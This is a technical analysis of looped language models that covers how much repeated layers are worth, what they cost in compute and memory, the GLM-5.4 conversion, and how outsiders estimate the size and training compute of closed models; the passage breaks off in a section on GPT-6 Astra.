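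Looping looks best in the same paper's comparison of looped and ordinary models with equal parameters and equal data. A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on Core, close to the 25.5 of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. But at predicting text, it closed only about half of the gap between ordinary models of the two sizes. It ran the middle third of its layers eight times, with gradients through four of the loops. By the formula for truncated training, that takes more than twice the compute per token of an ordinary model with 770 million parameters, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model takes only about 1.7 times as much.

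Running such a model also takes more compute and memory. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated that when a developer keeps all the layers of a 1.1-billion-parameter model and loops the block eight times, each generated token takes 6.4 times the compute. Every pass also needs its own cache, so a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can handle 16 texts of 4,000 tokens at once instead of 105.

### Does the gain level off?

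Under the power law, the equivalent parameter count keeps rising forever as the loop count goes up, only more and more slowly. Chen and colleagues doubt this, since another pass brings in no new weights. They trained models with 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 billion active parameters on 100 to 500 billion tokens, with up to eight loops and up to 16 times as many experts as each token uses, which gave them more than 1,000 measurements of loss. They then tested three formulas for what looping adds to the parameter count:

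$$(r-1)\,N_{\text{rec}} \qquad (r^{\varphi}-1)\,N_{\text{rec}} \qquad \kappa_1 N_{\text{rec}}\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/\kappa_2}\right)$$

In the linear formula, each repeat is worth as much as a new block. The power law comes from Schwethelm and colleagues. In the bounded formula, κ₁ limits the total gain and κ₂ sets how many loops it takes to approach that limit. Chen and colleagues fitted each formula to ordinary dense models with at most eight loops, then used it to predict the loss with 16 loops. The typical error was 0.257 for the linear formula, 0.031 for the power law and 0.009 for the bounded formula. The bounded formula was also the most accurate for model sizes and amounts of data left out of the fit.

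*Parcae* uses the linear formula in its own training law and still predicts the loss of new models to within 1.3 per cent. This works because it fits the law separately for each model size, so the other constants can offset the formula's overestimate of what loops are worth. They can't do this in a linear law that also has to predict the effect of adding real parameters.

For a dense model, the fitted ceiling κ₁ is 0.37, so even endless looping would be worth only about a third of one extra block. The table shows the gain from looping, measured in new blocks, under each formula. It uses Schwethelm and colleagues' exponent for the power law and Chen and colleagues' final coefficients for the bounded formula.

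| Loop count | Linear | Power law, φ = 0.46 | Bounded, dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.60 | 0.37 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of almost three at four loops. With the bounded formula, the looped model that stores 410 million parameters would be worth about 465 million parameters instead of 580 million.

Part of the conflict may come from what each team held constant. Schwethelm and colleagues shrink the block as they add loops, so every model has 20 effective layers. Chen and colleagues keep the whole block, so eight loops take their smallest model from 20 effective layers to 132 and their 1.0-billion-parameter model from 32 to 228. An extra pass probably adds less to a model that is already very deep. Chen and colleagues also trained on at least 100 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 2 to 60 for Schwethelm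 and colleagues' ordinary models. The training recipes differ too, and Schwethelm and colleagues warn that values of φ measured against different ordinary models aren't comparable. Neither team varied these factors separately, so the explanations above are guesses. Both teams still found that a repeat is worth well under one new block and that the first repeat is worth the most.

Experts raise the ceiling because the router can pick different ones on each pass. For a model with a billion active parameters, the fitted ceiling is about 0.64 of a block with eight times as many experts as a token uses, and about 0.8 with sixteen times as many. Both are above 0.37 but below one new block. The gain may be limited because the router mostly sends a token back to the same experts. With the eightfold pool, a token had used only 1.2 times as many distinct experts after two passes as after one, and 1.7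 times as many after eight. Lee and colleagues had already argued for combining the two designs in *Sparse Layers Are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (May 2026). According to Chen and colleagues, Lee's team found that experts improve looped models, but its main experiments used only two loops and so couldn't show how the benefit changes with more.

Chen and colleagues also used their law to find the best design for a training budget of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP under different memory limits. If the weights have to fit into 3 gigabytes, the predicted best design has a billion active parameters and two loops. If they can take up 10 gigabytes, it has 1.6 billion active parameters, more experts and no looping. This fits with *Parcae* in that looping is a good use of compute only when the developer can't store more weights.

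### Equal time instead of equal operations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built the Loopie models, make the strongest claim for looping in large-scale training. In *Loop the Loopies!*, they write that their model beats an ordinary one trained with the same compute budget. They accept that earlier looped models were compared with ordinary ones that had used far less compute. They overstate this gap for Huginn, which they say should be compared with an ordinary model of 112 billion parameters, more than twice Huginn's unrolled count.

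The larger Loopie model has 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active. It runs each of its 27 layers twice in a row, rather than running the whole stack twice. The ordinary model it was compared with has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active, and 48 layers. Gao and colleagues trained both on 800 billion tokens. On the average of eight benchmarks, the ordinary model led at first, but Loopie overtook it after roughly 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead. They repeated the comparison at four smaller sizes, with ordinary models of 0.15 to 1 billion active parameters, and the looped model did better each time.

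"The same compute" here means the same time on the same machines. Storing fewer layers leaves room in each chip's memory for larger batches of text, which the chip processes more efficiently. Gao and colleagues used the time this saved to make Loopie wider and slightly deeper, until a training step took as long as the ordinary model's. They estimate that Loopie does about 1.42 times as many operations per token as the ordinary model. They disclose this, but readers who see only the abstract could easily miss it.

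A developer who pays for machines by the hour has good reason to compare models at equal time. But Loopie's advantage on that measure depends on the hardware, because it comes from chips that had been short of memory, and other chips or better software could shrink it. Most forecasts and legal thresholds use FLOP, so equal time is the wrong measure for them. Loopie's FLOP budget was 42 per cent larger, so its win doesn't contradict the finding by Schwethelm and colleagues that looped models do worse at equal FLOP. The two teams also measured different things, one benchmark scores and the other loss.

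The order of the loops may also have helped. In a test on the smaller Loopie model, repeating each layer in place did slightly worse than repeating the whole stack until about 1.2 trillion training tokens, and better after that. Most of the other experiments described here repeat a whole block and use far fewer training tokens, so they may miss a benefit that appears late in training.

Even so, Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops. They compared models that run their layers several times with models that have several times as many distinct layers, and found that the marginal benefit of looping was largest at two loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B and GLM-5.4 also run their repeated layers twice. Their developers may have had other reasons for this choice, but under both the power law and the bounded formula, the benefit per repeat is greatest at two loops.

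### Stored facts and reasoning

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same loss can be good at different things. Supporters of looping often argue that loss understates its benefits, because the extra depth helps with reasoning while having fewer weights mainly reduces how many facts the model stores. There is reasonable evidence for the claim about facts, but less for the claim about reasoning.

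*LoopMTP* credits Frey and colleagues (2026) with finding that the number of distinct parameters governs how many facts a looped model can store. The *LoopMTP* models kept improving at predicting general text up to nine loops, but on sets of questions, mathematics and code they did best at seven loops and slightly worse at nine.

Chen and colleagues' largest test shows the split most clearly. They compared the two models from the earlier example, a looped mixture of experts and an ordinary one about twice as large, each trained with about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The looped model ran five loops and used about 1.8 times as much compute per token, so it trained on 3 trillion tokens and the ordinary one on 6 trillion. (The earlier example assumed equal numbers of tokens.) On two reasoning benchmarks, the looped model averaged 36.5 and the ordinary one 36.4. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the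 looped model scored 27.0 and the ordinary one 39.8, and over all 14 benchmarks it trailed by 46.9 to 50.2. Sharing weights may explain only part of the missing knowledge, because the looped model also trained on half as much text.

Schwethelm and colleagues' results fit the usual account less well. They refitted their law to the loss on correct answers to particular kinds of question. φ was 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for questions about a given passage, both higher than the 0.46 for general text. By this measure, sharing weights hurts a model less on facts than on general text. The ordinary models still had the best results on factual questions at every budget. On mathematics and simple reasoning puzzles, the differences between looped and ordinary models were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same model. The larger pair, trained at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, also scored about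 the same on the reasoning puzzles. Models this small are poor at such tasks with or without loops, so the test couldn't have revealed much advantage from looping.

### How far this is from the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The runs behind φ = 0.46 used at most a millionth of that, and the two larger runs used to check the result took about a fifty-thousandth. Chen and colleagues' matched test and the Loopie comparison come closest to GPT-4's compute, at roughly a thousandth.

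The loss gap in Schwethelm and colleagues' experiments stayed about the same from their largest regular budgets up to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is some reason to expect it to persist in larger models. Because each further drop in loss takes more compute than the last, closing a constant gap of 0.06 nats would take a growing share of the training budget. On the other hand, a better design like hyperconnections could shrink the gap, and large commercial models are mixtures of experts, for which the bounded formula predicts a higher ceiling. An equivalent parameter count for a frontier model is therefore an extrapolation over at least three orders of magnitude in compute, from experiments whose estimates of what four loops are worth differ by a factor of almost three.

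## Adding loops after the main training run

In most of the comparisons above, the looped models were trained with loops from the start, but developers can also add loops later. They can raise the loop count of a model that already loops, repeat some layers of an ordinary model without further training, or give an ordinary model some extra training with part of it repeated. All three methods raise the compute per token at inference while adding little or no training compute.

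### What a loop costs in use

Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2(N_once + r × N_rec) FLOP per token for both input and output tokens. With the same weights, the 8-billion-parameter example takes 24 billion FLOP per token with two loops, 40 billion with four and 72 billion with eight.

Each loop depends on the result of the one before, so a chip can't run the loops in parallel. With four loops, a token in the example passes through 80 layers instead of 32, and the model takes roughly 2.5 times as long to generate it if nothing else changes. Storing the weights only once saves little time, because a repeated block of several billion weights is far too large for the small, fast memory beside the chip's arithmetic units. The chip has to fetch the block from its main memory again on every loop.

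Looping does save memory. At two bytes per weight, the example model needs 16 gigabytes, while an ordinary model with the same computation per token needs 40. The KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, offsets some of this saving. In Huginn, each pass through a layer adds two lists of 5,280 numbers per token to the cache. With 32 loops and two bytes per number, that comes to 2.8 megabytes per token, or 11.4 gigabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens, compared with 7 gigabytes for the weights.

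Huginn can work with a much smaller cache. Geiping and colleagues gave each token a fixed number of slots for the repeated block, so that with four slots the fifth loop overwrites the results of the first. This would cut the cache from 11.4 gigabytes to 1.7. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, the model scored 5.86 with four slots and 5.63 with the full cache, a difference too small to count as an improvement. But Nanbeige4.2-3B got worse when its two passes shared a cache, so not every looped model can save memory this way.

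### Raising the loop count of a model that already loops

The table shows Huginn's accuracy at different loop counts, along with the compute and memory it needs. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, which consists of exam questions with four possible answers, and 50% on WinoGrande, which consists of sentences with two possible readings.

| Loop count | FLOP per token | Cache for 4,096 tokens | MMLU | WinoGrande |
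|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 billion | 0.7 GB | 23.6 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 16 billion | 1.7 GB | 23.3 | 55.2 |
| 8 | 28 billion | 3.1 GB | 24.9 | 55.6 |
| 16 | 52 billion | 5.9 GB | 29.2 | 57.8 |
| 32 | 100 billion | 11.4 GB | 31.4 | 59.4 |

Going from 16 loops to 32 nearly doubles the compute and adds about two points on each benchmark. Looping has a much larger effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Huginn solves none of them with one loop and 34.8 per cent with 32, or 42.1 per cent under more lenient marking. Its one-loop scores barely changed between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, so almost everything it learned in that time depends on running more than one loop.

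How many loops are useful depends on the task. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, Geiping and colleagues report that eight loops get close to the best result. (Their table shows a jump from 48.7 at 16 loops to 65.2 at 32 that doesn't appear in their chart. The most likely explanation is that the table's last row uses a different scoring rule.) On a set of hard science questions, accuracy levels off after 8 to 12 loops if the prompt contains only the question. It levels off at about 20 loops with one worked example and at about 32 with 25 to 50 examples, apparently because the model uses the extra loops to process the examples.

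The levelling off occurs because Huginn's design encourages the state to settle as the loops go on, so later loops tend to change it little. Running the model for more loops than usual therefore does little harm. A version that averages the weights from many points late in training solved 38.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems with 64 loops, twice the average number in training, though the weight averaging may explain all of the gain over 34.8 per cent.

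A model can also loop without benefiting from it. In an earlier, failed attempt at training Huginn, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop and predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32. Geiping and colleagues caught this by testing both settings. Someone who knew only the loop count would have overestimated how much useful computation the model did.

Random loop counts in training, like those used for Huginn, aren't strictly necessary. The models in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) trained with a fixed number of loops, and in use they still improved with each loop up to that number. It's unclear from the paper whether they would improve beyond it. Saunshi and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each loop count, running a block of four layers between 1 and 12 times. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of effective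 depth. By that rule, going from one loop to two helps as much as going from six to twelve, which takes six times as many extra layer passes.

### Huginn's "50 billion parameters"

With 32 loops, Huginn does as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, but it scores like a much smaller one. Geiping and colleagues call it roughly comparable to the first version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that uses about a seventh as much compute per token. Huginn scores 31.4 on MMLU, compared with 28.4 for OLMo-7B, and 34.8 on GSM8K, compared with 6.1. The later OLMo-2, also with 7 billion parameters, scores 60.6 on MMLU and 61.9 on GSM8K.

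Huginn trails OLMo-2 partly for reasons other than looping. OLMo-2 trained on 4 trillion tokens, five times as many as Huginn. Huginn's training also left out the gradual reduction in the size of weight adjustments that usually comes at the end and tends to improve a model. Part of the gap comes from missing facts. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Huginn trails OLMo-2 by 8 points when it has to answer from memory and by 4 points when the prompt includes a relevant fact.

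Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn that runs the block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, it solved 1.8 per cent of the GSM8K problems, while the looped version solved 9.0 per cent. This is good evidence that looping helps when the number of parameters and the data are fixed. But the looped version had used about seven times as much training compute, and comparing it with a model of 3.5 billion parameters can't establish that it is equivalent to one with 50 billion.

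The claims for Ouro involve a milder version of the same confusion. Zhu and colleagues report that their models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks, and they describe the parameters as two to three times as efficient. Both models run four loops, so they unroll to about 5.6 and 10.4 billion parameters. They use far less memory than the models they match but need 30 to 40 per cent more compute per token.

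### Letting the model decide when to stop

If some tokens need fewer loops than others, running the maximum for every token wastes compute. Huginn can stop early without being trained to. After each loop, the software compares the model's latest prediction for the next token with the previous one, and it stops looping when the two are almost identical. Under this rule, Huginn averaged 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Its MT-Bench score hardly changed, at 5.56 with early stopping and 5.63 without. A token that stops early has no cache entries for the loops it skipped, so later tokens use the entries from its last loop.

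Ouro uses its trained gate for this. After loop j, the gate gives a probability λⱼ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop n is then

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1-\lambda_j)$$

and the model stops as soon as this passes a threshold q. Suppose the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops. The running total is 0.2, then 0.6, then 0.84. With q at 0.5, the token gets two loops, with q at 0.8 it gets three, and with q at 0.9 it gets all four.

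To train the gate, Zhu and colleagues measure how much each loop lowers the loss on each token and teach the gate to continue when the improvement exceeds 0.005. The target changes gradually around that threshold. By their formula, a loop that lowers the loss by 0.05 gives a target probability of 0.9 for continuing, while a loop that doesn't lower it at all still gives 0.44. They also had to add a term to the training objective that spreads out the stopping points, because otherwise the gate learns to always use the last loop.

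With early stopping, r in the compute formula becomes the average number of loops per token. If half the tokens in the 8-billion-parameter example stop after two loops and half run all four, the average is three, and a token takes 32 billion FLOP instead of 40. Whoever runs the model chooses q, so two companies serving the same weights can spend different amounts of compute on the same text. The choice can affect safety as well as accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro gave fewer harmful answers as the number of loops rose, even beyond the number used in training, so the results of a safety test at four loops may not hold for the same model at two.

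### Looping an ordinary model without training it

Nearly all released models come from training without loops. Simply running some of their layers again usually makes them worse, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, describe a way to do it that often helps slightly. (This is a different group from Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, whose law for looped mixtures of experts appeared earlier.)

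A transformer layer takes in a state and adds an update to it. Write g(x) for the state that comes out when x goes through a group of middle layers, so that the update is g(x) − x. Running the group twice adds roughly two full updates, and the layers after it then receive a state unlike anything they saw in training. Chen, Li and colleagues instead run the group K times and add only a fraction of the update each time:

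$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\,\big(g(x_k) - x_k\big)$$

After K passes the state has moved about as far as in one ordinary pass, but the model has recalculated the direction along the way. The idea comes from solving differential equations numerically, where many small steps follow a curve more closely than one large step. The recommended version then averages the result with the output of a single ordinary pass, which keeps it close to the kind of input the later layers were trained on.

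Running the layers six times in the naive way lowered one model's average score on 16 tasks by 17.7 points, while the new method's small steps kept accuracy steady at anything up to 24 passes. Further passes bring no further gain, though, because they only make the same result more exact. The method therefore can't keep turning more compute into better answers, whereas Huginn's loop can, up to a point.

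Chen, Li and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose by more than 0.3 points in 27 of them, stayed within 0.3 points in 12 and fell in the other six. The losses were concentrated among small models trained to imitate larger ones. The best result came from a model with 4 billion parameters, whose score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 57.1 to 59.8. The same model gained 2.0 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but that is nine more correct answers out of 448 and could easily be chance.

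Some of the larger gains may also come from choosing among settings. The paper describes a single recipe for all models, but its main results use the best configuration for each model family, and one of the gains came from looping early layers instead of middle ones. The most convincing test is on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, for which the researchers fixed the settings before scoring anything. An extra pass through three of its 48 layers improved all eight accuracy scores by 0.2 to 1.1 points, with an average of half a point. The benefit is small, but the extra pass needs only about 6 per cent more compute per token.

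The effect depends heavily on which layers are repeated. In a 28-layer model, running the middle four layers twice raised the 16-task average by 0.55 points. Running the middle six twice lowered it by 0.8 points, and running all 28 twice lowered it by 27.7. Mixture-of-experts models usually do better when each layer is repeated before the next one runs. If the whole group is repeated instead, the router sends tokens to different experts on each pass, and a model not trained to loop can't make use of the change. But in models that loop during training, access to different experts seems to be part of why the second pass helps.

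Unlike Huginn's repeated block, an ordinary model's middle layers also don't pull the state toward a resting point. Chen, Li and colleagues tried several mathematical methods for finding such a point faster, and none reliably did better than the small steps. Anyone with a model's weights can use the technique without changing the parameter count or the training compute. Going by these results, though, it adds about a point of accuracy at best on most tasks, and larger gains probably require training.

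### Converting a finished model

Further training lets the rest of the model adapt to the loop. One early method, *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* by Bae and colleagues, converts an ordinary model into one that repeats a shared block. According to Zhu and colleagues, each pass also gets its own small set of correction weights, so the passes differ slightly. These weights count toward N_once because each is used on only one pass, but there are too few of them to change the arithmetic much.

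The largest known conversion is Z.ai's GLM-5.4, announced on 23 November 2026. Z.ai made it by further training the finished GLM-5 with 28 of its layers running twice. The company says that models that loop from the start of training do worse than ordinary ones with the same compute, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, 2026). This agrees with what Schwethelm and colleagues found in much smaller models. Z.ai therefore had the model acquire most of its knowledge as an ordinary transformer and added the loop afterwards.

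Z.ai tested the approach on a model with 30 billion parameters, where it raised total training compute by about 10 per cent. The company reports the clearest improvements in mathematics, scientific reasoning and long texts. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the score rose from 19.17 to 30.42 per cent, or from just under six problems to just over nine, according to OhmyNews' *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"*, a Korean article that also promotes another company's product. If the result holds up, that is a large gain for 10 per cent more compute. The loop's share of the gain depends on whether the ordinary model also got 10 per cent more training, since extra training on well-chosen data can raise mathematics scores by itself.

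GLM-5.4's compute per token depends on its number of layers. Vultr, a cloud company that hosts Z.ai's models, lists the previous version, GLM-5.3, with 78 layers. If GLM-5.4 kept them, each token now goes through 78 + 28 = 106 layer passes, 1.36 times as many as before. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports 40 billion active parameters for GLM-5. Multiplying that by 1.36 gives an unrolled active count of about 54 billion, near the lower end of the 40 to 80 billion range that the public figures allowed before.

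Training compute rose by much less than the compute needed to run the model. If converting the full-sized model took the same proportion of extra compute as the 30-billion-parameter test, an estimate from active parameters would be about 10 per cent too low for training and 26 per cent too low for running the model. The increase in training compute would be well below the one-third threshold that EU guidelines apply to modified models. If a model looped from the start and ran its backward pass through every loop, the two errors would be about the same size.

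Z.ai also reduced the memory that the second pass needs. According to OhmyNews, the two passes share one set of cache entries for distant parts of the text and keep separate entries only for the most recent part. The loop therefore adds little cache, even with a text of a million tokens. GLM-5 uses sparse attention, in which each token looks up only a selection of earlier tokens, and the second pass reuses the selection made by the first.

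### The comparison with models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion parameters, is as capable as models with 2 to 3 trillion. The loop can't explain a ratio that large under any of the formulas for the value of a repeated layer. Even if each repeated layer were as good as a new one, GLM-5.4 would only match a model with 106 distinct layers of the same kind, which would have about a trillion parameters, half of Z.ai's lower figure. With the exponent of 0.46 that Schwethelm and colleagues measured, the equivalent parameter count is about 850 billion.

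Those formulas measure loss on general text, and repeating a layer may help more with mathematics than with general text. OhmyNews quotes Z.ai making a similar distinction, that tasks based on memory benefit from more parameters and tasks based on reasoning from more computation. But the comparison with much larger models most likely also reflects Z.ai's training data, its later training, and the age of whichever models it had in mind. Even without looping, a 750-billion-parameter model can match an older or less carefully trained model three times its size.

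Z.ai had published no complete benchmark results when it announced GLM-5.4, and the iXBT article notes that nobody outside the company could yet check the claim. Z.ai had not opened API access to the model and was holding back the weights until it finished its safety work. The previous version, GLM-5.3, scored 32 on an independent index that the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, which gives 60 per cent of its weight to private questions or hidden answers. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, no model with released weights scored higher, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A later score for GLM-5.4 on the same index would show how much the new version improved, but not how much of the improvement came from the loop, because Z.ai also added image understanding and further training in coding.

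### Fewer tokens at a higher cost each

A looped model may do some of its reasoning in the loop instead of writing it out. If this reduces the number of tokens enough, a task can take less compute even though each token takes more. On some benchmarks, GLM-5.4 used 10 to 14 per cent fewer tokens for reasoning, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, which attributes the figure to Z.ai's own tests. OhmyNews reports 10 to 15 per cent and describes it as a gain in efficiency.

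Let s be the fraction of tokens saved. With 28 of 78 layers running twice, the compute for writing an answer changes by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{28}{78}\right)(1 - s)$$

An answer with 10 per cent fewer tokens takes 22 per cent more compute than before, and one with 14 per cent fewer takes 17 per cent more. The model would have to write 26 per cent fewer tokens to break even. If Z.ai had achieved the same reduction in tokens by repeating only eight layers, the answer would take 1 to 5 per cent less compute than before.

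The calculation leaves out the prompt, which also has to run through the loop. An agent that reads 10,000 tokens of code and writes 2,000 tokens would use a third more compute with GLM-5.4, even after a 14 per cent saving on what it writes. Some answers may also be very long despite the average saving. Z.ai acknowledges that the model sometimes reasons for too long and keeps rechecking its work. The company is studying a version that uses more loops for hard tasks than for easy ones, which could reduce the average compute. It plans to increase both the number of parameters and the depth of computation in its next model.

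Compute per correct answer can fall even when a model uses more compute per token. Suppose an attempt at a problem takes 1.2 times as much compute and succeeds 1.59 times as often, which is the improvement in success rate Z.ai reports for its 30-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. Each correct answer then takes about a quarter less compute. The two figures come from models of very different sizes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a developer could reasonably call such a model more efficient.

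Price and speed don't reveal the extra compute either. Mynavi News reports that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan get 1.5 times as many tokens from GLM-5.4 as from GLM-5.3 for the same quota. Each token therefore costs them a third less, though it probably takes a third more compute. GLM-5.4 writes up to 200 tokens per second at quiet times and 70 to 80 at busy ones, a much larger difference than the second pass should make.

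## Estimating a closed model's size and compute from outside

Companies that keep a model's weights private usually also keep its parameter count, training data and architecture secret. Outsiders therefore estimate its size and compute from public information such as leaks, the number of chips or the price per token. These methods measure roughly the same thing for an ordinary model, but they produce different estimates for a looped model because some depend on the stored weights and others on the computation.

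### Parameters and tokens

The most direct method is to calculate training compute as 6ND from a known or leaked parameter count N and number of training tokens D. According to *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to counting chips whenever it has enough information. Chip-based estimates usually need an assumption about how busy the chips were.

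If the outsider doesn't know about the loops, though, 6ND gives too low a figure. Raschka reports that Nanbeige4.2-3B's developers trained it from scratch, with the loops, on 28 trillion tokens. For a model with 3 billion parameters, 6ND gives 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but the second pass through the layers probably brings the true figure close to 10²⁴. Nanbeige's published code shows the second pass, but a leaked parameter count for a closed model may come without a loop count.

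Epoch AI labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, in nine cases out of ten. An estimate counts as confident if it follows from reported details without further assumptions. An analyst who overlooked Huginn's loops could therefore label its 6ND figure confident, although it is 7.4 times too low. For a model with two loops, the same mistake causes an error of at most a factor of two, which is within the margin even for a confident estimate.

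### Chips and time

The second method needs no parameter count:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

GPT-4 makes a good worked example. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Taking 95 days and 35 per cent utilisation:

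$$25{,}000 \times (95 \times 86{,}400) \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.35 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{25}$$

This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁵. The full ranges for time and utilisation give 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI still classes its GPT-4 estimate as speculative, because the inputs come from secondhand reports.

This method still works for looped models, because repeating a layer occupies the chips just as running a new layer would. However, looping can affect utilisation. In the equal-time comparison described earlier, Loopie's utilisation was about 1.42 times the ordinary model's, so an outsider who assumed the ordinary model's utilisation would underestimate Loopie's compute by about 30 per cent. Overlooking four or eight loops in 6ND would cause a much larger error.

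Outsiders can sometimes estimate the number of chips in a data centre from its power supply. Epoch AI calculates the power draw per chip by multiplying the chip's rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. This gives about 1.4 kilowatts for a 700-watt H100, so 100 megawatts would supply roughly 73,000 H100s.

A closed model's training compute, C, can be estimated from the number of chips used and the training time, but its size can't be estimated from these alone. If the number of training tokens, D, is also known, dividing C by 6D gives an ordinary model's parameter count, N. For a looped model trained with a full backward pass, the same calculation gives the unrolled parameter count, which counts the looped parameters once for each pass through the loop.

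### Price and speed

Analysts also infer a model's size from its price and speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* does this for GPT-4o, which was much cheaper and faster than GPT-4. Epoch modelled how quickly and cheaply a provider could run GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. It concluded that a model that comfortably generates more than 100 tokens per second for each user has to be much smaller than GPT-4. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports the resulting estimates of about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion.

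A simplified version shows why speed depends on size. To write a token, the chips have to fetch every weight they use from their main memory. This puts a ceiling on speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes per weight} \times (N_{\text{once}} + r\,N_{\text{rec}})}$$

The loop count appears because the chips fetch the repeated block again on every pass. Suppose a group of chips can read 40 trillion bytes per second and each weight takes one byte. An ordinary model with 200 billion parameters can then write at most 200 tokens per second for one user. So can all of these looped models:

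| Looped share of the weights | Loop count | Parameters stored | Parameters inferred from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 200 billion | 200 billion |
| 36% | 2 | 147 billion | 200 billion |
| 100% | 2 | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| 50% | 4 | 80 billion | 200 billion |
| 100% | 4 | 50 billion | 200 billion |

Price doesn't distinguish the models either, because every model in the table uses the same compute per token. The smaller models take up less memory, so a provider could fit them on fewer chips, but customers can't see how many chips the provider uses.

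This method therefore overestimates the size of a looped model, whereas 6ND underestimates its compute. Using the inflated size in 6ND cancels the two errors if the model was trained with the same loop count and a full backward pass, but not if the developer added the loops late in training. For GLM-5.4, the unrolled active parameter count is 1.36 times the ordinary one, but the loops probably raised training compute by only about 10 per cent, so a speed-based estimate of training compute would be about a quarter too high.

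In practice, prices and speeds vary by more than two loops would change them, because providers set their own profit margins and decide how many users share a chip. GLM-5.4's second pass, for example, wasn't evident from its price and speed.

### Obscure facts

A fourth method tests how many obscure facts a model can recall without searching for them. An analyst gives the same questions to open models of known size, fits a curve of accuracy against parameters, and reads off the size that matches the closed model's score. If models store about b bits of knowledge per parameter, a model that stores K bits has at least K/b parameters.

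Unlike speed, the amount of knowledge a model stores should mainly reflect its distinct weights. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten explains that adding a new layer lets a model store more knowledge, while repeating a layer only lets it reuse what it has stored. The experiments on stored facts described earlier mostly support this, and Zhu and colleagues attribute Ouro's results to better use of knowledge rather than a larger capacity to store it.

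Results from Schwethelm and colleagues suggest that the method may still overestimate a looped model's size somewhat. On factual questions they measured an exponent of 0.58, which means a block that runs four times counts as 2.2 blocks. The method would then put their four-loop model, which has 410 million parameters, at about 650 million, well below its unrolled count of a billion. Their questions weren't chosen for obscurity, though, and extra loops may help a model work out an answer it hasn't memorised.

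The amount and choice of training text also affect what a model can recall. It can't recall a fact that its developer filtered out, and it may not retain one that it saw only once or twice. Even an accurate estimate of the parameter count N doesn't account for the loops, so using it in 6ND underestimates the training compute.

### Benchmark scores

When little else is public, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark results. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. It then combines the results from many benchmarks. Because newer models tend to get more out of the same compute, Epoch AI compared leading 2024 models only with models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

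Estimating a looped model's compute from its benchmark scores gives the compute that an ordinary model would need for the same scores. If scores follow loss, Schwethelm and colleagues' results imply that this method would underestimate compute by a factor of about 1.7 for a four-loop model and 2.5 for an eight-loop one. The estimate also depends on the benchmarks, and would be higher with tests of mathematics than with tests of general knowledge.

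### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's size, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes. The claim that Astra loops comes from one news report, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay posted the next day, The Information reported that OpenAI's approach resembles the one in Geiping and colleagues' paper and that the company limits its use to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

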